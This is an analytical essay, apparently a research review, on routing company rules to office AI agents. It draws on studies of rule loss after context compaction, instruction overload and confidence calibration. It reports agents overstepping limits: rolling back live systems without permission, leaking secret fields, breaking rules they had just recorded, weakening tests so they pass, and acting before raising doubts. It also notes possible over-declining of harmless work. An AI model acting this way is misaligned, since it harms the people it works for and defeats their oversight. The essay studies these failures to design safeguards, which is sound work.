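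This 0.6% and Chen's 38% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that losing a rule is harmless in realistic work. Chen counted whole runs, each ending in a request for the forbidden action. Salle and colleagues counted the intervals between compactions, and their runs averaged about 28 compactions each. They recorded 26 violations across the 60 runs, all involving the internet ban. For that rule alone, the violation rates were 1.8% without it and 0.9% with it.

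Missing rules explain very little of Opus 4.6's rule-breaking. In 10 of its 12 runs with violations, it broke a rule before any compaction, while the full instructions were still in its context. Better summaries would not have prevented those violations.

The results from recorded user sessions are less reassuring. Half of the lost instructions never became relevant again. Of the 24 that did, agents disobeyed 7 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for instructions that the summary had kept. This difference, too, could be due to chance. The effect may also depend on the type of instruction. Agents disobeyed 4 of 7 lost instructions on how to work, but none of 6 lost limits on what they could touch.

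Santos-Grueiro's 90 trials without an unsafe proposal are the strongest reassuring evidence, but they have three limits. The rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of the runs, and finding no unsafe proposals in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The requests were neutral and never asked for the forbidden action. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy in every run, so the agents were never entirely without it.

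Smaller trials in the same paper did find violations. Each of 24 pairs of runs on a document task had one run with the rule and one without. Agents disclosed protected information in none of the runs with the rule and in 4 of those without it. In one pair, the rule was never to reveal a secret field. The model GLM 5.2 exported the document with the secret in it when the rule was absent, and chose a redacted export when it was present. When the final request was for the forbidden action, the number of runs with disclosures rose from 4 to 7 without the rule and stayed at zero with it.

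### Why the rates differ so much

An agent can break a rule only if it has the means. Ying and colleagues tested this by separately varying whether the rule was in the agent's context and whether the agent had a tool for the forbidden action. The agent always had a safe way to proceed. Ying and colleagues omitted the rule deliberately, so their figures measure what agents do after a rule is lost, not how often rules are lost.

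In six kinds of office and technical work, five models never took a forbidden action when they had no tool for it, with or without the rule. When they had the tool, they took the action in 9% of runs with the rule and 55% without it. In ten other kinds of work, all under time pressure, the rates were 0% with the rule and 62% without it. On four of these ten, Ying and colleagues also shortened the context but kept the rule, and no agent broke it in 100 runs.

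The 62% is an average, and the rate varied widely by task and model. Agents rolled back a live system without permission in all 25 runs of one task, but granted someone privileged access in only 5 of 25 runs of another. Tencent's hy4-preview took forbidden actions in 30% of runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 92%. The table compares these results with the others.

| Test | What could lead to the forbidden action | Broken without the rule | Broken with the rule |
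|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, ten kinds of work | A tool offered a quick way to finish an urgent job | 62% | 0% |
| Chen | The user asked for it | 38% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | The user said to continue | 37% | 8% |
| Salle and colleagues, user sessions | Later work touched on the instruction | 29% | 19% |
| Santos-Grueiro, document task | A neutral request, with an unsafe option available | 17% | 0% |
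| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding a program | The internet could help (rate per interval between compactions) | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Santos-Grueiro, 90 trials | A neutral request, with hints of the policy in the tools | 0% | 0% |

Much of the variation comes from how directly the task leads to the forbidden action, and a summary can make the task lead there more directly. In the rollback task, the original instruction told the agent to prepare a plan for rolling back a failed software release, but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. The summary gave the goal as recovering the service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. Given that text, a rollback was the obvious next step, and hy4-preview carried it out. When the same summary also contained the prohibition, the model asked the release owner for permission.

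When the router fails to load a rule, the agent can still read the user's request. An agent told to "prepare a plan" has a reason to stop after preparing the plan, so Ying and colleagues' rates may overstate the danger of an ordinary miss on that task. They don't overstate it for the Hartley request, because the employee wants the draft sent outside the company.

Training also affects how often an agent breaks a rule that has disappeared. Five of Chen's nine rules were specific to a company, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. The other four matched norms that models already learn in training. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points for the company rules and by 6 points for the others. The largest increases were 67 points for a rule that all email must be in English and 62 points for the ban on outside email. Among the other four, deleting data from a live database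 rose by 14 points and reading a secret key by 10. Disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off security logs didn't rise at all.

Sending a contract to a supplier is normal and helpful in most offices, so a model couldn't learn from its training that this company forbids it. General safety tests mostly probe norms that models do learn in training, so an agent can score well on them even after losing every rule its own company wrote.

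Finally, the agent may be able to recover the lost information. Salle and colleagues point out that most coding tests leave the agent's work on disk, so an agent that has forgotten which feature it was building can read its own code. Some rules leave similar traces. If the office agent has been quoting prices in euros, the half-finished quotation shows it. The contract rule leaves no trace, because an agent obeys it by not sending something. The full text is still in the company's files, but nothing prompts the agent to look there.

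The hints in Santos-Grueiro's trials suggest putting a short prohibition in the email tool's description, which the software normally supplies whenever the agent can use the tool.

### What to assume about a particular rule

A designer should assume that if the router misses the contract rule, the agent will often break it. Employees will explicitly ask for the forbidden action, training doesn't discourage it, and the agent's earlier work contains no reminder of the rule. In Chen's outside-email task, the closest match, agents broke the rule in 62% of runs after compaction. That figure includes runs where the summary kept the rule, so the rate was probably higher in runs where the rule was lost.

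A rule against disclosing social security numbers depends less on the router, because most models will refuse to disclose them even without it. Chen's 21 runs had no violations, but that result is compatible with a true violation rate of about 13%, and the results for the live database and the secret key show that models sometimes break such norms. Where a violation would do serious harm, a low rate in a small test doesn't justify letting the router decide whether the agent sees the rule.

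An agent has little reason to break a rule like the internet ban at any one step, but a long task gives it many chances. The violation rate per step will therefore look reassuringly low, and designers should calculate the rate for a whole task before relying on the per-step figure.

These published rates can't replace running the designer's own tasks with and without the rules. At least some runs should be long enough to trigger compaction, with the rule loaded partway through and, near the end, a request that tempts the agent to break it. Until the designer has run such tests, it is prudent to assume a 100% violation rate when a safety-critical rule is missing and an ordinary request could lead the agent to break it, since the rollback task reached that rate.

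The designer can also make the second selection matter less by having the router put the selected rules in the system prompt, or run again after every compaction and before the agent's next action. Software can also exempt rules from compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning.

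## How well agents follow rules that are always shown

A designer who doesn't trust a router can instead put all 200 rules in the system prompt, where compaction doesn't affect them. A router is worth building only if it works better than this, which depends on how often agents break rules they can see.

### What a router has to beat

Rules that are always shown cost money at every step, whether or not they apply. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites an ETH Zurich evaluation in which files of standing instructions raised the cost of running coding agents by more than 20% and tended to make the agents less successful. Some rules also do harm outside the situations they were written for. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of "always use conda", which causes failures in projects that use a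 different tool to manage software packages.

Rules can also conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents on small programming tasks with and without a 278-word rules file. One rule called for idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. The fourth, Codex, followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. A router might not have helped, because both rules are relevant to the task and a good router would load both.

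The main argument for showing an agent every rule is that a router can't leave out a relevant one. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, which had 823 checkable rules for contributors. When agents were told where the rules were and to consult them, they searched for them in only 28.9% of runs and broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. When the researchers collected the rules in one file and told agents to read it, compliance rose by about 9 points. Agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules, so difficulty finding the rules explained only a small part of the violations.

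Experiments that claim a benefit for routing don't always compare it with showing every rule. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) wrote 15 rules for a coding agent from records of past failures and had the agent load only those relevant to each instruction. Abnormal behaviour, such as weakening a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% of runs with no rules to 26.7% with routed rules. This shows that the rules helped, but the comparison didn't include an agent that was always shown all 15, which would have been few enough to show every time.

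### From ten rules to several hundred

In IFScale, a 2025 test, 20 models that are now old wrote business reports that had to include up to 500 specified words. According to Kutomanov's review of the field, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the best model included 68% of the words when given 500. Liu and colleagues rescored the published reports and found that every model followed at least 92% of instructions when given ten.

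*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how well five newer models follow 10 to 160 rules about the wording and layout of a short essay. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of essays that obeyed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

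These scores overstate the risk to any single rule, because one slip fails the whole essay. If slips were independent, Sonnet 5 would have followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because slips tend to occur together. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) describes a model that met each of eight constraints about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If its slips had been independent, it would have met all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Even on the estimate that assumes independence, Sonnet 5's failure rate per rule grew more than fivefold between 10 rules and 40.

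The kind of rule matters as well as the number. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) combined instructions from different categories and found a much steeper decline. Models followed about 96% of instructions given one at a time, but with twenty at once, a Claude Sonnet model followed 60%, a Gemini model 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. The paper attributes the decline to interference between instructions. It also notes that no error appears when a model drops an instruction, so an operator would have to check for each one separately.

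Liu and colleagues tested lists as long as the office agent's. They put rules in the system prompt and measured how often models followed the same rules as the list grew. Each rule required particular words in a reply, usually only in one kind of text, such as an email. Sonnet 5.5 followed the applicable rules 55% of the time with 40 rules in the list and 31% of the time with 200. Haiku 4.5 fell from 25% to 11%. Sonnet 5.5 still followed more rules in total with the longer list, about 17 per task compared with 8, because that list contained more of the rules that applied.

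The same paper models such lists mathematically. Each rule has a value when the agent follows it and takes up some number of tokens, and the agent can follow only a limited number of rules on average. Liu and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, a list of every rule worth including on its own can be arbitrarily worse than the best selection.

The fall from 55% to 31% probably exaggerates the problem for the office agent. About 53 of the 200 rules applied to each task, and the model had to satisfy all of them in one reply, whereas the Hartley email might involve five. McMillan tested a single rule in an instruction file that otherwise contained ordinary project guidance. The rule required Claude Code to put a short marker at the start of every function, or block of code, it wrote. Sonnet 4.6 obeyed it in 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines and in 64% when it had 500, and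 the differences between file lengths could be due to chance. The experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Compliance varied more with the task, from 71% when the agent built a new page to 45% when it reworked an existing one.

Agents may struggle when many rules apply to the same task, but much less when the other rules they see don't apply to it. This would explain both results. If so, a router that removes only inapplicable rules helps little, because it still has to load every rule that applies.

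### Prohibitions in long conversations

An agent can also follow a rule less reliably as the conversation grows, even if the rule never leaves its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that this happens with prohibitions but not requirements. In the experiment, an agent investigating a software fault read a policy file at its second turn. The file had three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time. It avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

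A company that monitors its agents by checking for required text, such as an incident number, would have seen nothing wrong. Gamage suggests that the model loses track of the policy as other text accumulates. Another possibility is that the model keeps including the incident number by copying its earlier responses, which give it no similar example to copy for a prohibition. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

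The title claims more than the data support. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four of the 12 models, and one of these, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed almost perfectly throughout. In the other three, most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed three of the other four prohibitions in at least 87% of reports, but its compliance with the fourth, a ban on code blocks, had fallen to 53%. Models also failed to follow requirements. Qwen 3.5 never added a required closing marker to more than 47% of its reports. All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage hasn't tested whether compliance with a ban on disclosing passwords would fall at the same rate. Kutomanov's review also describes a 2026 experiment in which a demanding second task made models worse at following requirements but hardly affected their compliance with prohibitions.

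There is better evidence that compliance with rules in general falls over time. Kutomanov describes a test of 50-turn conversations in which compliance fell by more than 11% with a single rule and by more than 38% with several. Repeating the rules near the end of the context often helps. In one experiment from 2024, it raised compliance by 22 points on average, and in one from 2026, it often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. Gamage proposes repeating prohibitions every few turns, before compliance is likely to have fallen below half, but none of the three conditions in Gamage's experiment tested this. The software could repeat the contract rule in one sentence at the end of the context before each step.

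### Rules that agents read and then broke

Some agents break a rule soon after reading it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a second signature. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it in the request, and in 32.2% when the same rule was in a document that the task pointed to. Instructions and automatic reminders to finish the job raised these rates to 8.5% and 43.6%.

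With the reminders, the text of the rule had appeared before the agent first used a work tool in 98.3% of the document violations. A judging model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

A skill file reaches an agent in much the same way as these documents, and an agent may be less likely to follow a rule that arrives that way. Recall alone is therefore not enough to judge a router. Lee and colleagues didn't test rules in the system prompt, and the best place for rules may depend on the model. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

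Showing a model a rule can make violations more common. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models on 200 computer security incidents with and without a written policy in the prompt. The policy slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the violations involved steps that required approval. Designers therefore need to run tasks with and without a rule, even when no router is involved.

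### Facts that a visible rule doesn't supply

An agent may have the right rule in its context but lack the fact that makes the rule apply. In one case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, an employee asks the agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", is a staffing plan that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing in its name or location shows this.

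Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each worked through 60 risky cases. Without the company's policy in the prompt, they committed a violation in 286 of 300 runs (95.3%). With the general rules in the prompt, they did so in 122 runs (40.7%). The first figure may be unusually high because the prompt told agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

The added rules didn't say which files were restricted or which contacts had left the company, so in many of the remaining 122 violations the agent couldn't have known that a rule applied. But missing facts don't explain all of them. Every model lacked the same facts, yet with the rules in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed violations in 25% of the risky cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. The better models may have treated the rules as a reason to decline when they were unsure. The published counts don't show how much harmless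 work they also declined.

The researchers built a system called Sentinel to supply the missing facts. It is an action gate, a check that runs outside the agent just before an action. Sentinel uses a map of the company's people, documents and projects, which includes details such as who works outside the company and who may see each file. When the agent proposes an email, Sentinel adds the resulting flow of information to a temporary copy of the map and tests seven conditions, including whether every recipient is still an active contact. It then allows the email, blocks it or asks for clarification. Sentinel also tracks which files the agent has read, so it can block a summary that would pass an internal report to a business partner.

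Sentinel classified 93.0% of runs correctly, while a simple scan for sensitive words and figures classified 68.8% correctly. Sentinel missed 37 of 304 violations, and the scan missed 182. However, the researchers gave Sentinel a complete map of a small invented company. A real company would have to build and maintain such a map.

For the contract rule, an email tool could supply the missing fact about Dana by labelling each address as internal or external before sending.

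### When routing is worth the misses

Suppose the agent follows the contract rule with probability s when the router has loaded it into a short context, a when it is always shown among all 200 rules, and n when it is absent. If m is the router's miss rate, routing leads to fewer violations when

(1 − m)(s − a) > m(a − n).

The left side is the gain from a shorter context when the router loads the rule, and the right side is the loss when it doesn't. Solving for m gives the highest miss rate at which routing still breaks even:

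m < (s − a) / (s − n).

If s is 99%, a is 97% and n is 40%, the router must miss the rule less than 3.4% of the time for the agent to follow it more often than with all the rules shown. Nobody has measured these values for the contract rule, though 40% is close to the 38% of runs that complied after compaction in Chen's outside-email task. With a miss rate of 3%, about the best that models achieved with task skills in Claude Code, the agent would follow the rule 97.2% of the time, barely more than the 97% without a router. With a miss rate of 10%, it would follow the rule 93.1% of the time and break it more than twice as often as without one.

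Whether routing works better than showing every rule depends heavily on how much the long list reduces compliance. In Liu and colleagues' test, Sonnet 5.5's compliance fell from 55% to 31%, and the required words appeared by chance about 5% of the time. At those rates, a router could miss almost half of the applicable rules and still do better than showing every rule. If the list's length makes no difference, as McMillan's results suggest, any miss makes routing worse than showing them all. The contract rule is probably closer to McMillan's case because few other rules govern the same email, but the company would have to test this with its own rules.

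The designer can also show the contract rule all the time and route only the other 199. When the contract rule applies, the agent has the same short context a perfect router would have given it, so routing that rule too could not improve compliance with it. The drawback is that the context is one sentence longer and there is a little more competition for the other rules.

That loss in compliance grows with the number of always-on rules. Suppose that keeping 40 safety-critical rules always on lowers compliance with each from 99% to 98.5%, and that n is still 40%. A router would then do better only if it missed each rule less than about 0.8% of the time. To show that its router met this threshold, the company would need roughly 350 independent trials per rule with no misses.

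## Using the router's own uncertainty

A router would miss fewer rules if it also loaded the ones that only might apply. This requires a score for how likely each rule is to apply and a threshold above which the software loads the rule. The theory comes from selective prediction, in which a classifier decides the cases where it is confident and abstains on the rest.

### Chow's rule

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, with deriving the best policy of this kind in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out how errors and abstentions trade off. The designer sets a penalty for an error and a smaller penalty for abstaining. For each case, the classifier gives its best answer unless the expected penalty for that answer is higher than the penalty for abstaining. *Classification with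 Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between.

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are among the 200 cases where it is least certain. If it abstains on those 200, its coverage falls to 80% and its error rate on the cases it decides falls from 5% to 1.25%. A designer can set a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best policy in all three cases is to abstain when the expected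 loss exceeds a cutoff. So the designer needs a score that ranks cases well by expected loss, and a sensible cutoff.

A classifier may have to abstain often to keep its error low. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a network that labels photographs the option to abstain. They could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the right label would be among the network's top five guesses for 98% of the photographs it labeled, but it labeled only about 60% of all the photographs.

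### Abstaining by loading the rule

A router that is unsure whether a rule applies can load it and let the agent decide. This takes less work than abstaining does for a photograph classifier, where someone else must then label the photograph. The router loads a rule both when it probably applies and when the router is unsure, so it needs one cutoff instead of Chow's two.

The router can also abstain more broadly by loading a whole group of rules, such as every rule on outgoing messages, when a request could fall under several headings. It can also ask a person or stop the task. Asking interrupts an employee, so it makes sense mainly when loading another rule wouldn't settle the matter, for example when the agent has the contract rule but nothing shows whether Dana works outside the company.

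### The threshold follows from the costs

Let p be the probability that a rule applies. Loading it wastes C_false if it turns out not to apply, so the expected cost of loading is (1 − p) × C_false. Leaving it out costs C_miss if it does apply, so the expected cost of leaving it out is p × C_miss. Loading is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

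Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same threshold for any yes-or-no classifier. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false load, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The router should therefore load the contract rule even when the chance that it applies is only 0.2%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point with credit cards, where it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

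In the earlier example, the agent complies 99% of the time with the rule and 40% without it, so failing to load the rule when it applies raises the chance of a leaked contract by 59 percentage points. Loading the rule when it doesn't apply uses some tokens and perhaps slightly reduces compliance with the other rules.

For a one-sentence rule, these costs make routing pointless. Suppose a leak does $10,000 of damage and tokens cost $5 per million. Loading 20 unnecessary tokens costs a hundredth of a cent and a miss costs $5,900, so the threshold is about 1 in 59 million. No router can estimate a probability that small, so the company should always load the rule. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is more realistic for a rule that runs to several pages and makes the agent noticeably worse at the rest of its task, or for one whose breach does moderate damage. The rest of this section assumes that the contract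 rule has grown into a long rule of this kind, with definitions, exceptions and an approval procedure.

### Only the lowest scores matter

With a threshold of 0.1%, the router loads a rule whether it gives the rule a probability of 5% or 95%. Its reliability therefore depends on the cases it scores below 0.1%. If it is well calibrated there, the rule applies in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases. To confirm this by the 3/n bound, a tester would need to check about 3,000 such cases and find none where the rule applies.

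Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, can hide a failure in this range. It groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share that proved right, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the contract rule applies at 0.5% of steps and the router always gives it a probability of zero. The router misses the rule every time it applies, yet its calibration error is only half a percentage point.

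Test sets can also distort the probabilities. A tester might build a set in which the contract rule applies to half the requests, although it applies to only 1% of real ones. Elkan proved a formula for correcting this, provided that the test requests to which the rule applies resemble the real ones to which it applies, and that the same is true of requests to which it doesn't apply. The formula multiplies the odds for a given request by the ratio of the rule's overall odds in real use to its overall odds in the test set. Here the overall odds are 1 to 99 in real use and 1 to 1 in the test set, so the ratio is 1/99. A probability of 10% in the test means odds of 1 to 9, which the formula corrects to 1 to 891, or about 0.11%, only just above the threshold.

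### How often confident models are wrong

Researchers mostly measure calibration on exam-style questions, not on routing. Their results are still relevant to routers, because giving a rule a near-zero chance of applying is a very confident prediction.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of agents that answer questions, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. In the clean version of the test, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 83% were right. Burying the evidence barely changed either figure. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Most rules are irrelevant to most requests, so a router should be wrong much less often than Sol was. But to justify a threshold of 0.1%, its confident rejections would have to be wrong about 170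 times less often than Sol's confident answers.

The same model can look well calibrated in one test and badly calibrated in another. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested 12 models on chemistry questions. Several, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average confidence of 99% or 100% but got only 56% to 72% of the answers right. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%. Yet on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a calibration error of 8.6 percentage points, close to Opus 4.6's 6.9. A published calibration score therefore doesn't reliably predict how well calibrated a model will be on a company's own rules.

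Average calibration error can also hide how well calibrated a model is when it is most confident, which is what matters most for a router. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of about 12 percentage points. In the highest confidence band, GPT-5.2's error was 0.8 points and Gemini's was still 12. The paper concludes that acting on high confidence would be unsafe for most of the models it tested. GPT-5.2 was an exception, but even its 0.8-point error is eight times the 0.1% threshold.

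Guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, do a job closer to a router's. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models but had less reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard also made many more errors at above 90% confidence than the paper's own model. A company that picks its router by accuracy alone could therefore get confidence scores that are useless for setting a threshold.

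### Models that have doubts and go ahead anyway

Even a well-calibrated model makes avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstained on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt helped. The models are now old, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it.

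Newer agents have a similar weakness. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, but should refuse or ask in the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. Across the models, agents behaved correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high and was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

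Agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to report. When a problem emerged partway through a task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen it in a tool result. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An office agent could see Dana's outside address, send the Hartley draft, and only then mention the problem. So it is safer to have ordinary code compare a score with a threshold than to tell a model to hold back when it is unsure.

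### Three sources for the score

The simplest score is stated confidence, which the router gets by asking a model for a number. Any model can give one, but the numbers tend to bunch. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong. If a router only gives 0%, 5% or 10%, a designer can't separate the cases just above 0.1% from those just below.

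Token probability gives finer distinctions. The software asks the model whether the rule applies and reads off the probability of "yes" as its next word. But the probability that the model says "yes" differs from the probability that the rule applies. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that a model that is 70% confident in its best answer will be right most often if it always gives that answer, so its token probability would be 100%.

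The surrounding text also changes token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and varied only the prompt before it, using five open models and four sets of questions. Token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the prompt that had produced the answer, where 50% is chance. Stated confidence did so 70% of the time, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. A threshold set with one prompt may therefore fail when someone edits the prompt.

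A third score comes from running the router several times and counting how often it picks the rule. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that agreement between a model's answers only weakly predicted correctness. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but repeated runs of any model can share the same mistake. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found agreement more useful for agents. Using agreement across up to ten runs to decide when to abstain worked about as well as using a threshold fitted to labelled tasks.

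Ten runs can't measure a probability of 0.1%. Even if a router picks a rule in 5% of runs, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time. Repetition is more useful if the software loads every rule that any run selects. If each run has a 70% chance of picking a rule, five independent runs will all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. This won't help with the contract rule when the request contains no sign of a contract, because every run is missing the same information.

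None of the three methods is best everywhere. Ding compared stated confidence, agreement and a form of self-assessment on 50 science questions, and the differences were well within the margin of error. The ranking can also change on rare cases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on diagnosing rare diseases. One model's token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time for the less rare diseases but 36% for the rarest, which is worse than chance. On the rarest diseases, the same model's stated confidence ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, while a smaller model's stated confidence was close to chance.

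Training can improve the scores, but proportionally less on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence and used training to cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, still slightly worse than the untrained model's error on familiar ones.

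### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

If applicable rules mostly score higher than inapplicable ones, a designer can use labelled cases to set the threshold without treating the scores as probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to do this that comes with a guarantee and works with any score, however badly calibrated.

For the contract rule, the designer collects n cases in which the rule applies, none of which helped to build the router, and records the router's score for each. At any threshold, the misses are the cases that score below it. The designer then chooses the highest threshold, and so the least inclusive, for which

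n/(n + 1) × observed miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target.

Since the observed miss rate is the number of misses divided by n, this is the same as

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen case as a miss, which makes the guarantee work. If the next case is like the others, it is equally likely to have any rank when all n + 1 cases are ordered by score, so the chance that it falls among the lowest few is easy to calculate.

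Suppose the company has 500 cases and a target of 1%. The six lowest scores are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0015, 0.0031 and 0.0040.

| Load when the score is at least | Misses among the 500 | (misses + 1) / 501 | Meets the 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0 | 0.20% | Yes |
| 0.0004 | 1 | 0.40% | Yes |
| 0.0011 | 2 | 0.60% | Yes |
| 0.0015 | 3 | 0.80% | Yes |
| 0.0031 | 4 | 0.998% | Yes |
| 0.0040 | 5 | 1.20% | No |

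The designer chooses 0.0031. If no threshold qualifies, the method loads the rule every time. This happens whenever there are too few cases, because with n cases the left side can't be less than 1/(n + 1), even with no misses. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 cases, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999.

The method doesn't limit false loads, so the designer has to count them separately, using cases where the rule doesn't apply. A threshold of 0.0031 might load the contract rule at 5% of the steps where it doesn't apply if the score is good, or at 90% if the score is poor. At 90%, the company could drop the router and keep the rule always on.

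Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum abstention rate needed to reach a target error rate. If a router misses 3% of applicable rules when it decides every case, it must abstain on at least (3% − 0.1%) / (100% − 0.1%), or 2.9%, of all cases to lower the miss rate to 0.1% on the rest. That minimum assumes that the score picks out exactly the cases the router would get wrong. If the score is unrelated to the router's errors, the miss rate on the remaining cases stays at 3%, however often the router abstains.

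In practice, the method comes very close to its target when new cases resemble the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a system that lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph, with a target of missing no more than 10% of those present. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed 9.96% on average.

### What a 1% guarantee promises

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the guarantee is an average over the random choice of both the calibration cases and the next case. If many companies followed the procedure, their average miss rate would be at most 1%, but a particular company could draw an unlucky set of calibration cases and get a worse threshold, with a miss rate above 1%.

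In the example with 500 cases, if the cases are independent and no scores tie, there is a 44% chance that the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 1%, and a 5% chance that the rate is above about 1.8%. With 99 cases and no misses, the chance of a true rate above 1% is 37%, and the chance of one above 3% is 5%. This is why 99 cases are enough for the method's 1% target, while showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1% takes about 300.

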